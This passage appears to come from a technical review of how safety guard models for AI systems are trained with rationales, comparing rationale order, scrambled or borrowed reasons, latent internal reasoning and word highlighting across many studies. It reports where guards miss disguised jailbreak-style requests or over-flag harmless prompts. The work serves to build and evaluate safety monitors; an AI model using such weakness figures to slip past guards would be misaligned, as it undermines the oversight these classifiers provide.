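Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested the order directly in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write rationales for three collections of multiple-choice questions on common sense and elementary science. They then trained three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, with the rationale either before or after the answer. Rationales helped in both positions, and more so after the answer, in all nine combinations of model and collection.

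They then scrambled the words of each rationale. For example, one question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would probably pitch a baseball faster. The original rationale is that bodybuilders are usually stronger, so they could throw faster. The scrambled version begins "Baseball a faster throw to ability greater a into translate".

In another test, the researchers kept only the 15 tokens of each rationale that most influenced the answer, out of an average of 36. They chose the tokens using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of a model's input contributes to its output. For the baseball question, the remaining words were "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster". The table averages accuracy over the nine combinations.

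| Text added in training | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| Full rationale, scrambled | 32.7 | 72.0 |
| 15 selected tokens | – | 74.2 |
| 15 selected tokens, scrambled | – | 73.8 |
| 15 words similar to the answer | – | 64.8 |

The average was 64.9 without any added text, so scrambled rationales placed after the answer kept about 86% of the benefit. Putting them before the answer badly hurt performance, because the model had to write a jumble of words and then base its answer on it.

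The choice of words mattered much more than their order. Words that merely resembled the answer did not help, so the useful ones seem to be those that connect the question to the answer. People were worse than the automatic method at picking them out. On the one collection where Wadhwa and colleagues tried both, average accuracy was 69.8% without any such words, 73.4% with words chosen by people, and 77.7% with words chosen automatically.

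These models don't seem to have needed the argument in the rationale. They may have learned that strength is relevant to throwing a ball, which the label "B" could not teach them, but they did not have to learn how one step follows from another. Wadhwa and colleagues also examined GPT-2's layers on questions it answered correctly. In 80% of these cases, the model trained with rationales after the answer gave the right answer a probability above 0.6 by layer 32, while the label-only model didn't reach that level until layer 44. The rationales therefore changed how the model arrived at its answer, even though it could answer without writing a rationale.

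Word order might matter more for a guard. "The user wants to harm the dog, not treat it" and "The user wants to treat the dog, not harm it" contain exactly the same words. A guard trained on scrambled versions of these rationales could learn that harm and treatment are relevant, but not which one the user wants. Questions about baseball and friction depend less on such distinctions, so the results of Wadhwa and colleagues may understate how much scrambling would worsen a guard's judgments.

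Even words from unrelated explanations can help somewhat. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rate how natural a conversation sounded, with or without explanations. The table gives the squared error of its ratings, averaged over seven test sets.

| Explanation used in training | Error | Share of the benefit kept |
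|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 | 45% |
| Random words from explanations with the same rating | 0.0150 | 53% |
| Real explanation | 0.0124 | 100% |

Shah and colleagues suggest that the random words act as noise that keeps the model from fitting its training labels too closely. But other language models produced both the ratings and the explanations, so learning their vocabulary may also have helped the model predict their ratings.

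### Borrowed reasons in a safety model

In October 2026, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, mostly at the company Fiddler AI, ran a similar test on a guard and repeated each training run many times (*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*). They trained the guard, a model with about 400 million parameters, on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0. An 8-billion-parameter Ministral model received each prompt with its human label and wrote one sentence justifying the label. For a question about local traffic, it wrote that the user wanted information for planning a trip. The guard learned to give the verdict first and then the justification.

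Alderete and colleagues trained the guard using either full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, here about 8 million. The table gives results in percent, averaged over 15 runs for guards trained on verdicts alone and nine for those trained with reasons. The first three rows use balanced accuracy, the average of the guard's accuracy on safe prompts and its accuracy on unsafe prompts.

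| Test | LoRA, verdict only | LoRA, with reason | Full, verdict only | Full, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| WildJailbreak (synthetic prompts, many disguised) | 55.7 | 69.0 | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| ToxicChat (real user traffic) | 76.8 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 86.3 |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful, wrongly flagged | 66.0 | 29.1 | 45.7 | 34.2 |
| Toxic prompts caught | 81.8 | 88.4 | 73.9 | 93.0 |

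On familiar prompts, reasons added 4.0 points under LoRA, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 5.4. The 1.3-point gain under full fine-tuning could be due to chance. Improvements were larger on unfamiliar prompts. Under LoRA, false alarms on prompts that only look harmful fell by more than half, and the guard caught more toxic prompts. The drop in false alarms under full fine-tuning is less certain, because they varied widely from run to run.

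Even the better guards did poorly on these harder tests. Alderete and colleagues gave the Ministral model that wrote the reasons no safety training, only an instruction to classify the prompt. It scored 77.7% on WildJailbreak and wrongly flagged just 2.6% of the harmless prompts that look harmful.

Part of the 4-point gain may also come from a weak baseline. When Alderete and colleagues halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, the LoRA guard trained on verdicts alone gained 1.7 points. They did not retrain the version with reasons at that rate, so its advantage could be smaller if both were well tuned.

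To find out what made the reasons useful, they replaced them with other text and retrained the LoRA guard.

| Text after the verdict | Balanced accuracy | Share of the gain kept | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 0% | 66.0 |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2 | none | 58.1 |
| Reason for another prompt, any label | 80.3 | 42% | 44.3 |
| Reason for another prompt, same label | 81.1 | 60% | 40.7 |
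| Reason for this prompt | 82.7 | 100% | 29.1 |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason, so length alone can't explain the gain. The guard learned to predict that sentence within a few hundred steps, and it then contributed almost nothing to training. Borrowed reasons stayed hard to predict throughout, and this difficulty may itself have helped, much as random words did for Shah and colleagues.

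Caruana's pneumonia network lost all of its benefit when he shuffled the extra targets among the patients. This guard lost only about half of its gain, so about half depended on having the right reason for each prompt. That estimate is rough because Alderete and colleagues ran the replacements on a later version of their software, and they warn that small differences between versions could change how they classify each outcome. The gain from reasons borrowed without regard to the label was also close to the smallest they could detect.

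The paper on adaptive thinking proposes another mechanism, which these replacements don't test. If a model is likely to give the wrong answer, it assigns a lower probability to the correct rationale. This raises the loss on those examples, so training concentrates on the cases that are difficult for the model.

Another classifier, reading only the trained guard's explanations with any verdict words hidden, identified the guard's verdict 97.6% of the time. This shows that the guard learned to write explanations that fit its verdicts, but not that it used those reasons to decide, since it wrote them afterwards.

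### Four formats on the same base model

*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) compared explaining before the verdict, explaining after it, and training on labels alone in a guard for text, images and audio. All three researchers work at FutureAGI, which sells the guard to businesses. They used LoRA to train 16 versions of Google's Gemma-3n model, one for each combination of four formats and four kinds of violation. The table gives the F1 score for detecting violations across all media.

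| Violation | Label only | Reasoning, then label | Label, then explanation | Reasoning, label, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 83.93 | 79.96 | 81.20 | 80.15 |
| Sexism | 89.56 | 87.23 | 90.66 | 84.37 |
| Privacy | 68.61 | 60.52 | 65.05 | 62.11 |
| Prompt injection | 95.83 | 93.58 | 94.49 | 93.70 |

(Prompt injection is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions.)

Reasoning before the label lowered the score for every kind of violation, by 2 to 8 points. Explaining after the label was better than reasoning first in all four cases, but sexism was the only case where it beat training on labels alone. Avinash and colleagues read some of the outputs and suspected that the versions that reasoned first sometimes "overthink" and reach a worse verdict by following speculative ideas. The reasoning and the explanations also differed in length and style, so the comparison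 of the two orders is not exact.

The results for privacy depended heavily on the medium. On text, training with explanations raised F1 from 69.26 to 74.73. This test set has only 495 texts, and the published scores imply about 71 errors for the model trained with explanations and 89 for the model trained on labels alone. On audio, explanations lowered F1 from 60.40 to 50.88, even though the clips were synthetic readings of texts from the same collection, with the same labels. These results therefore provide little evidence that explanations have a general effect on detecting privacy violations.

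Avinash and colleagues report one trained version for each format and violation, without repeated runs or error bars. Differences of a point or two, including the gain for sexism, could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a disadvantage of reasoning first is more convincing because the disadvantage appears in all four cases.

Another concern is that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote all the reasoning and explanations, also influenced the test labels. It proposed new labels for the data, and Avinash and colleagues checked samples of them. The relabelling changed about 21% of the original text labels, mostly from violation to acceptable. It covered 48,218 texts, as many as the training and test sets combined, so it must have included the test texts. Gemini's influence on the test labels should have favoured the versions that learned to imitate its reasoning, yet label-only training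 still did better in three of four cases.

The company's commercial interest doesn't explain that result either. Avinash and colleagues present explanations as valuable to their customers, but their own table shows that explanations usually reduce accuracy somewhat. They argue that the loss is often worth accepting because customers need explanations for audits and finding errors.

The order also determines how long a customer waits. On text, the version that explained afterwards took a median of 65 milliseconds to give the label and 653 to finish its reply. The system can block a message as soon as the label arrives and record the explanation later. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard that works similarly, deciding with its first token and explaining only on request.

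*ExPO-HM* (2025) found similar losses in classifying hateful memes. Models trained by standard methods to explain before classifying nearly always did worse than models trained to classify directly. The paper therefore proposes a special training method for models that explain first.

### ThinkGuard's critiques

The guard model in *ThinkGuard: Deliberative Slow Thinking Leads to Cautious Guardrails* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives its verdict first, then the categories of harm, and finally a critique explaining the decision, although the subtitle suggests that it reasons before it decides. The critique can therefore improve the verdict only through training.

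Wen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on examples from BeaverTails, with critiques written by GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, which were given the correct labels. The training loss was the sum of a classification loss and a critique loss. They also trained a second Llama Guard 3 on the labels without the critiques. The table compares the two guards by F1 and by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds.

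| Test set | F1, labels only | F1, with critiques | Area, labels only | Area, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7 | 82.3 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 79.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 80.5 |

Critiques raised the average F1 from 72.3 to 75.0. (Wen and colleagues report 74.8, but their four scores average 75.0.) All the improvement came from ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, which the guards had not trained on. F1 fell slightly on BeaverTails, the source of the training data. Alderete and colleagues' guard also improved more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones, which makes the pattern more believable than if only ThinkGuard had shown it.

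For unsafe texts, Wen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the guard also named the right categories of harm, so critiques may have raised the scores by helping the guard name the harm rather than detect it. They also report only one result for each guard, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

They also tested the order by training another version that wrote the critique before the verdict. The table gives results on BeaverTails for the two orders and for label-only training, all with 15,000 examples. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the separate categories, so rare kinds of harm count as much as common ones.

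| Output | Accuracy | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 79.1 | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| Critique, then verdict | 78.1 | 81.7 | 69.3 |
| Verdict, then critique | 81.2 | 82.3 | 76.4 |

With 15,000 examples, giving the verdict first was better on all three measures, but with 9,000 the version that wrote its critique first had the higher F1, 71.0 compared with 69.9. Wen and colleagues nevertheless describe giving the verdict first as consistently better. They also say that the advantage of critiques over label-only training grew with more data, which holds at 15,000 examples for accuracy and macro F1 but not for F1, where the label-only guard was ahead.

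The effect is most striking for rare kinds of harm. Compared with label-only training, writing the critique first lowered macro F1 by about 6 points, while writing it after the verdict raised it by 1 point. If Wen and colleagues had tested only the critique-first version, they would have found that critiques made the guard worse on every measure.

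## Training on rationales and leaving them out in use

ThinkGuard can still write its critique after the verdict, but some other guards write no rationale in use. Some developers train a guard on written reasoning and then have it output only labels, while others replace the written reasoning with latent reasoning.

### DT-Guard's three labels

In July 2026, researchers at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group published *DT-Guard*. Their guard, built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, labels a message's intent (normal, risky or attack), then the category of harm, then the safety level (safe, unsafe or borderline). For the message about the neighbour's dog, it might return "risky", "illegal activities" and "unsafe". The researchers put intent first because messages on the same subject can have different purposes, and they expected the model to judge safety better once it had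 named the purpose.

The intent label nearly determines the verdict. The training data contain 450,000 safe examples but 471,612 with normal intent, and 317,134 unsafe examples but 340,285 with risky or attack intent. The two differences add up to 44,763, exactly the number of borderline examples. Apparently every safe example has normal intent and every unsafe one has risky or attack intent, so outside the borderline cases the verdict follows from the intent label, which the guard writes first.

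GLM-5.1, a large language model, wrote the rationales and labels for the 811,897 examples, evidently without seeing the original labels, because its safety label sometimes differed from them. In those cases it judged the example three more times. If all three judgments supported a new label, experts checked that label. If the judgments were split, the example was labeled borderline.

Training has three stages:

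1. The developers fine-tune the model on a mixture of examples, some with a rationale before the labels and some with labels alone.
2. The model judges each training example three times. The developers fine-tune it further, with rationales, on the examples it got wrong every time.
3. On examples it got right once or twice, they use direct preference optimization, as GuardReasoner's developers did, with outputs that include written reasoning.

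In use, the guard writes only the three labels.

### A loss with two possible explanations

The ablation in *DT-Guard* shows how each addition changed F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages cover ten test sets of prompts and seven of replies. Every version gives its labels without reasoning.

| Training | Prompts | Replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intent labels, no rationales | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
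| Intent labels, no rationales | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| Intent labels, rationales on every example | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Intent labels, rationales on half the examples | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| Intent labels, rationales on all borderline cases and half the rest | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| The same, plus training on persistent failures | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| The same, plus preference training | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.878 |

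Putting rationales on every example lowered the average by 2.8 points. The developers attribute the drop to a mismatch between training and use, since the model had practised giving labels after a rationale and then had to give them immediately. But learning to write rationales may also have interfered with learning the labels, in which case the model would judge worse even when it wrote a rationale first.

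The paper does not report how the fully rationale-trained model scores when it is allowed to reason in use, a test that would help to separate these explanations. A score well above 0.856 would mean that the model had learned something from the rationales but the unfamiliar format was lowering its score. A score still near 0.828 would point to interference.

The even mix included about 400,000 examples with labels alone, so unfamiliarity with that format is unlikely to explain why the model trained on it scored 1.6 points lower than the model trained without rationales. The drop looks like interference from training on rationales. However, the average score rose by 2 points when the developers gave rationales to all the borderline cases instead of about half of them, which changed the format of only some 22,000 examples, less than 3% of the data. Either those examples had an unusually large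 effect or scores vary a good deal between training runs. The developers report no repeated runs that would show how much scores vary.

The selective version scored only slightly better overall than training without rationales, but its scores on some individual tests changed much more. F1 rose from 0.874 to 0.936 on XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts that look harmful, but fell from 0.798 to 0.702 on Sorry-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A guard that had only become less likely to flag prompts would show the same pattern.

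Hsieh and colleagues' small models benefited from training on rationales, though they also wrote none in use. Their training included a bare label for every example, whereas DT-Guard's mixed training appears to have shown each example in only one format.

Preference training added 1.4 points of DT-Guard's total gain of 2.7. Rationales helped produce the outputs compared at that stage, but the developers did not give the same preference training to a label-only guard, which might have gained as much.

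DT-Guard's lead over larger guards is doubtful too. *DT-Guard* reports an average of 0.852 on prompts for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The paper says it used the better of Qwen3Guard's strict and loose settings on each test. But it lists 0.617 on ToxicChat and 0.685 on OpenAI's moderation data, where *RealGuard* found 0.827 and 0.812 with the loose setting. Those two scores would raise Qwen3Guard's average to 0.886, the same as DT-Guard's.

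### Replacing written steps one at a time

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (May 2026) describes CoLaGuard, a guard trained to gradually replace written reasoning with internal steps. Its developers first fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama on GuardReasoner's data to write rationales before its labels. They then replace the first step of every rationale with one internal step, while still training the model to write the remaining steps and the labels. Each later stage replaces another written step, up to six, and a final stage deletes any rationale text that remains. The internal steps have no target of their own, so training shapes them only through the text and labels that follow.

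Normally, a language model chooses a token, converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and reads that as its next input. In an internal step it chooses no token. If h is the model's final internal state at the previous position, the next input is

x = αh + (1 − α) Σ p(v)e(v)

where e(v) is the embedding of token v, and p(v) is the probability that the model gives v as the next token, after discarding unlikely ones. Suppose that, partway through the message about the dog, the model gives "poison" a probability of 0.75 and "sedative" 0.25. The sum is then three parts "poison" to one part "sedative", so the model can carry both possibilities forward. CoLaGuard's developers lower α from 1 to 0.6 during training, and in the 8B version a small additional network adjusts the result before the model reads it.

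With α at 1, the model reads only its own previous state, as in an earlier method, Coconut. A guard trained that way averaged an F1 of 81.82, compared with 83.78 for CoLaGuard. The blend comes from *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), which found that badly constructed internal steps can be worse than none. An 8B model in that study scored 45.3% with latent reasoning but no blend, and 61.6% with no latent reasoning.

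CoLaGuard is about as accurate as the version of GuardReasoner without preference training. At 8 billion parameters, CoLaGuard's average F1 was 84.23 on prompts and 83.33 on replies, compared with 84.40 and 83.13 for GuardReasoner. CoLaGuard was 12.9 times as fast, taking 342 milliseconds per query instead of 4,408.

CoLaGuard's developers did not train a label-only model on the same data. They compared CoLaGuard with Llama Guard 3, which scored 8 points lower but was trained on different data. A label-only control matters here because Na found that, at 1 billion parameters, training on this corpus with labels alone worked as well as training with reasoning. CoLaGuard and GuardReasoner may score alike because of what both learned from the labels rather than the rationales.

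### What happens without the internal steps

CoLaGuard's developers also ran the finished guard with fewer internal steps. Average F1 was 80.92 with none, 82.31 with two, 82.43 with four and 83.78 with all six. They conclude that the steps contribute to the decision, which is fair for this model. But the model had learned to give its labels after six steps, so removing steps creates the same mismatch between training and use as in DT-Guard. A model trained from the start without internal steps might also reach 83.78.

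Research outside safety shows how much the result of such a test depends on the task and the training. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed the internal steps from small language models. A Coconut model's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic but barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, on a task of following links through a graph. Another Coconut model, trained with its stages partly out of order, did better on arithmetic without its internal steps, improving from 30.8% to 39.1%.

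As a second kind of evidence, the CoLaGuard paper plots the guard's internal states. The states for harmful and harmless texts start close together and move apart with each step, while in plain Coconut they are already apart at the start and change little. This comparison is a response to *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), which argues that Coconut's internal steps are mostly placeholders and that its gains may come from shortcuts. Such plots are weak evidence, however, because Aswal and colleagues found that patterns earlier researchers had taken for signs of latent reasoning also appeared in models that never feed their internal states back as input.

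CoLaGuard and GuardReasoner have similar average scores but differ on disguised requests. *RealGuard* reports that GuardReasoner-8B scored 96.60 on WildJailbreak and CoLaGuard-8B scored 88.47. Judging by LR-Guard's published error rates on that test, about nine in ten of its prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 95. If CoLaGuard raised few false alarms, it must have missed roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts. Written reasoning may help more against disguised requests than the averages suggest, although the two guards also differ in their final training.

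### Rationales or extra computation

*RealGuard*, whose guard was first released as LatentGuard, includes controls that help separate the effect of rationales from that of extra computation.

The developers start with a finished GuardReasoner and replace the rationales for its three tasks, one task at a time, with a single internal step each. In use, the guard repeats internal steps until it gives a high enough probability to a marker that ends the reasoning, up to a limit of six. The 8B version takes 1.6 steps on average. The table shows the mean F1 of GuardReasoner and of four copies trained further on the same data.

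| Further training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67 | 82.52 | 83.95 |
| Labels only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| Written rationales and labels | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
| Labels, with internal steps from the start | 82.18 | 84.03 | 83.97 |
| Internal steps replacing rationales gradually | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

The copy with internal steps from the start was given no written rationales in this training, yet it beat the label-only copy by 0.7 points at 1B and by about 1 point at the larger sizes. Gradually replacing the rationales added another 0.5, 0.4 and 1.1 points. So at the two smaller sizes, more than half of the latent guard's advantage over the label-only copy came without further rationales. The experiment can't show what internal steps would do for a guard that had never been trained on rationales.

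The label-only copy may also be a weak baseline. At 8B, further training on labels lowered GuardReasoner's score by a full point. RealGuard's training makes ten passes through the data, and a control that did the same could easily have overfitted. Na's label-only encoder has about a twentieth as many parameters as the 8B label-only copy, yet it scored almost the same (82.90) after a single pass through the same corpus. Each figure in the comparison comes from one run, but RealGuard's full version had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.2 points across three runs, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the larger gaps.

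Latent reasoning might also preserve the intermediate scores that an operator needs for a strict threshold, because its internal steps involve no random choice of words that could commit the guard to one side. These experiments didn't measure this, and developers of latent guards have mostly compared F1 or accuracy at a default threshold, not recall at 1% false positives.

### A control with no internal steps

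In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model that receives a list of rules with each message. The model takes four internal steps for the user's intent and six for the relevant rules, then outputs a verdict and the number of any broken rule. They trained it on about 40,000 examples, with reasoning generated by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been given the correct verdicts.

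They tested versions with different numbers of internal steps on DynaBench, a set of conversations with long lists of rules. They made the test harder by shuffling the rules and sometimes deleting the rule that the conversation broke. Accuracy was 68.14% with no internal steps and 72.19% with ten. Written reasoning reached about 73.1% but took nearly five times as long.

LPG has a control that CoLaGuard lacks, a version with no internal steps that learned from the same examples. LPG's normal training also includes writing out the full reasoning. If the control had that training too, the 4-point gap measures the effect of the internal steps alone; otherwise, it also includes the effect of the rationales.

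Li and colleagues also removed parts of the training loss one at a time. One part trains the model to rebuild a short summary of the teacher's reasoning from the internal steps. Another trains the guard's internal state just before the verdict to match the state it would have after reading the full written reasoning. Removing the matching part lowered accuracy on GuardSet-X, a test with one rule per message, by nearly 20 points, more than removing the reconstruction part did.

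A drop this large is suspicious because it would bring the guard down from 96.85% to about 77%, close to the 75.60% that the base Qwen model scored without any of this training. The guard seems to have learned very little from the remaining training losses, even though they included the correct verdicts for thousands of examples from the same collection. If the version with no internal steps also lacked state matching, it was a poor baseline for DynaBench too.

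### Letting the reconstruction shape the verdict

RealGuard uses a separate model to explain its verdicts on request, but its developers block that model's gradients from reaching the guard, so learning to explain cannot change the verdicts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (October 2026) takes the opposite approach with LR-Guard.

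LR-Guard learns from ARBITER, the guard by the same team that argues both sides before deciding. Both are built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. LR-Guard processes its 32 internal positions together in a single pass, where CoLaGuard must finish each step before starting the next. Its training loss is the sum of three parts:

- a distillation loss, which pulls its internal states and label probabilities towards ARBITER's;
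- a verdict loss, which compares its labels with the correct ones and also covers the unsafe words it marks;
- a reconstruction loss, which compares the reasoning it rebuilds from its internal states with the reasoning ARBITER wrote.

When ARBITER's label is wrong, training ignores that label and ARBITER's final weighing of the arguments, and gives its two arguments a quarter of their usual weight. Separate added parameters do the reconstruction, but gradients from the reconstruction loss flow back into the states LR-Guard uses to reach its verdict. The verdict could therefore benefit from features learned for reconstruction, an effect Caruana calls eavesdropping.

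The table gives F1 for ARBITER and LR-Guard on prompts. The LR-Guard scores average three runs, whose standard deviations range from 0.15 to 1.05.

| Trained on | Tested on | ARBITER | LR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 | 87.23 | 88.00 |
| Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard | 84.23 | 82.91 |
| Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | 71.81 | 70.38 |
| WildGuard | Aegis 2.0 | 81.85 | 82.28 |
| WildGuard | WildGuard | 89.10 | 88.87 |
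| WildGuard | ToxicChat | 67.98 | 69.25 |
| ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 | 78.86 | 79.36 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuard | 73.39 | 73.80 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 82.30 | 83.69 |

LR-Guard scored higher in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 0.2 points higher across all nine, so the two guards are about equally accurate. LR-Guard was 19 times as fast when handling one prompt at a time and 11 times as fast with 50 together.

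The paper includes neither a label-only model trained in the same way nor a version of LR-Guard without the reconstruction loss. The nearest substitute is the model without reasoning from Islam and colleagues' earlier study, which used the same base model and datasets. LR-Guard beat it in seven of the nine comparisons, by up to 5.6 points, and lost in the two where models trained on another dataset were tested on ToxicChat. But the earlier model was trained with the usual loss, which dilutes the label's contribution, while LR-Guard's loss weights the label separately. Blocking only the reconstruction gradients in LR-Guard would isolate the benefit of learning to explain and would need little new code.

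The developers tested whether the internal positions influence the verdict. For each prompt, they replaced the states at those positions with states from a different prompt of similar length that the guard had classified correctly. The probability of the correct verdict generally fell when the other prompt had the opposite label, and rose on average when it had the same label.

The guard clearly uses these states, but the rise is hard to explain if they hold reasoning about the particular prompt. Reasons for refusing to help with a forged passport should not help a guard judge the message about the dog, whereas a stored signal meaning "unsafe" would help whatever the prompt. The choice of donors may also explain part of the rise, since every donor was a prompt the guard had classified correctly, while the recipients included some it had misclassified.

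Replacing a guard model's internal states with an average can test whether they hold information beyond the verdict. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) used this method on general reasoning models and concluded that internal steps held useful information for arithmetic problems but not for two sets of logic problems. For a guard model, the average would have to come from prompts with the same label, so that it kept the verdict signal and removed everything else.

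LR-Guard's rebuilt reasoning doesn't settle the question either. A person checked 100 examples and found that it preserved the meaning of all three parts of ARBITER's reasoning in 72. But the parameters that rebuild the reasoning can also draw on the prompt, which may be nearly enough to produce a fluent explanation. *RealGuard* measured this directly for its own explanations. For the 8B guard, the explaining model wrote acceptable explanations 87.73% of the time when it had access to both the conversation and the guard's internal states, and 83.75% of the time when a version of it saw only the conversation.

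## Marking the words that make a text unsafe

RealGuard's explaining model usually wrote an acceptable explanation from the conversation alone, so an explanation can sound reasonable without depending on the guard's decision. Marked words are easier to check because they have to come from the message. They also give the model a label to learn from for every word. The labels below are from one training example for a guard called LEG, where 1 means unsafe.

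| Tell | me | how | to | hack | into | an | account | and | steal | personal | data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some developers use such labels to train the model to give the marked words more attention weight, so that they contribute more to its summary of the text. Others put two output layers on a shared encoder, one for the verdict and one that predicts whether each word is marked. Developers can also train a language model to write the marked words, such as "hack" and "steal personal data", after its verdict, as LR-Guard does.

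The choice between classifying each word and listing unsafe phrases affects what the model learns from harmless texts. A word classifier can learn from "How to kill a computer process?" that "kill" can be harmless. A model that lists unsafe phrases learns little from that question except that the text as a whole is safe.

### Highlights in hate speech

For *HateXplain* (2020), Mathew, Saha and colleagues collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators classified each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hate speech or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that justified the label, averaging between five and six per post.

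The researchers averaged these highlights into a target for how much attention BERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters, should give each word. They then added a loss that penalized differences between BERT's attention and the target. Normal posts had no highlights, so their target gave every word equal weight.

Accuracy barely changed, but bias fell. A biased classifier may treat any mention of Muslims or women as a sign of hate. To measure this, Mathew and colleagues calculated how often a model ranks a toxic post (hateful or offensive) above a normal one, depending on which of the two mentions a particular group. They combined the results for ten groups, giving the worst results the most weight. The table also includes two models from a later study, *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (Kim, Lee and Sohn, 2022). All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

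| BERT trained on | Accuracy | Both posts mention the group | Only the normal post does | Only the toxic post does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 69.0 | 76.2 | 70.9 | 75.7 |
| Labels, with attention matched to highlights | 69.8 | 80.7 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| Hidden words, then labels | 70.0 | 79.0 | 67.7 | 80.9 |
| Hidden highlights, then labels | 70.4 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 85.4 |

Before teaching BERT the labels, Kim and colleagues trained it to predict highlights that had been hidden in each post. Their control model spent this extra stage predicting hidden words instead. Predicting words accounted for most of the gain in accuracy and about half of the gain when both posts mention the group. But it made the model worse at recognizing harmless posts about a group, while predicting highlights made it better. The highlights, rather than the extra training alone, therefore seem to have reduced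 false alarms.

The reason attention training helped is less clear. After the training, BERT's attention matched people's highlights less closely, with word-level F1 falling from 49.7 to 41.1. The benefit also varied with the model. In an older recurrent network, training on highlights lowered the score for harmless posts about a group from 66.2 to 63.6, although Mathew and colleagues write that every measure of bias improved.

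In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) varied only the weight of the highlight loss in their BERT model, from 0 to 100. The F1 for matching people's highlights rose from 12.2 to 67.8. The F1 for verdicts stayed between 66.9 and 69.4, a spread that could be mostly chance, and the score for posts that mention a group stayed between 71 and 72. On Portuguese posts, that score fell from 90.1 without highlights to 84.6 at the highest weight. So a model can learn to highlight the words people highlight without getting better at judging the text.

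Eilertsen and colleagues applied the highlight loss only to offensive and hateful posts, and to only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, which might explain why bias did not improve. In the earlier studies, Mathew and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also gave the model targets for normal posts, which may have taught it that a group's name is not evidence of hate. No one has compared the two approaches directly.

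Highlights may help more on unfamiliar data. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers for two general language tasks to rely on the words that people highlighted. This made little difference on data like the training set but greatly improved performance on other datasets, even when only a few examples had highlights.

### How LEG learns two tasks

LEG, the guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, marks the words that make a prompt to an AI assistant unsafe. It has two classifiers that share an encoder. One classifies each word using the encoder's output for that word, and the other classifies the whole prompt using a weighted average of the outputs for all the words.

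Human highlights are expensive, so LEG's developers had GPT-4o-mini mark the words. They asked it two questions about each prompt: why the prompt was considered safe and which words made it so, and why it was considered unsafe and which words made it so. They kept the marks only if both answers agreed with the prompt's human label. Language models tend to accept whatever a question assumes, but to pass this test GPT-4o-mini had to contradict one of the questions. For the hacking request, it called the prompt unsafe both times. It listed "hack into" and "steal personal data" in one answer and "hack", "steal personal data" and "account" in the other, and the overlap gave the labels in the table above.

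About two thirds of the prompts in Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard passed this test, as did 86% of those in ToxicChat. For the rest, the safety model had only a verdict to learn from. These were probably the more ambiguous prompts, such as the one about the neighbour's dog, where marked words might have been most useful. On 50 prompts from each collection, GPT-4o-mini's marks agreed moderately with one expert's (a kappa of 0.44 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Most disagreements were about where a phrase ends, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone".

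If V is the verdict loss and W the word loss, LEG minimizes

L = V/(2a²) + W/(2b²) + log a + log b

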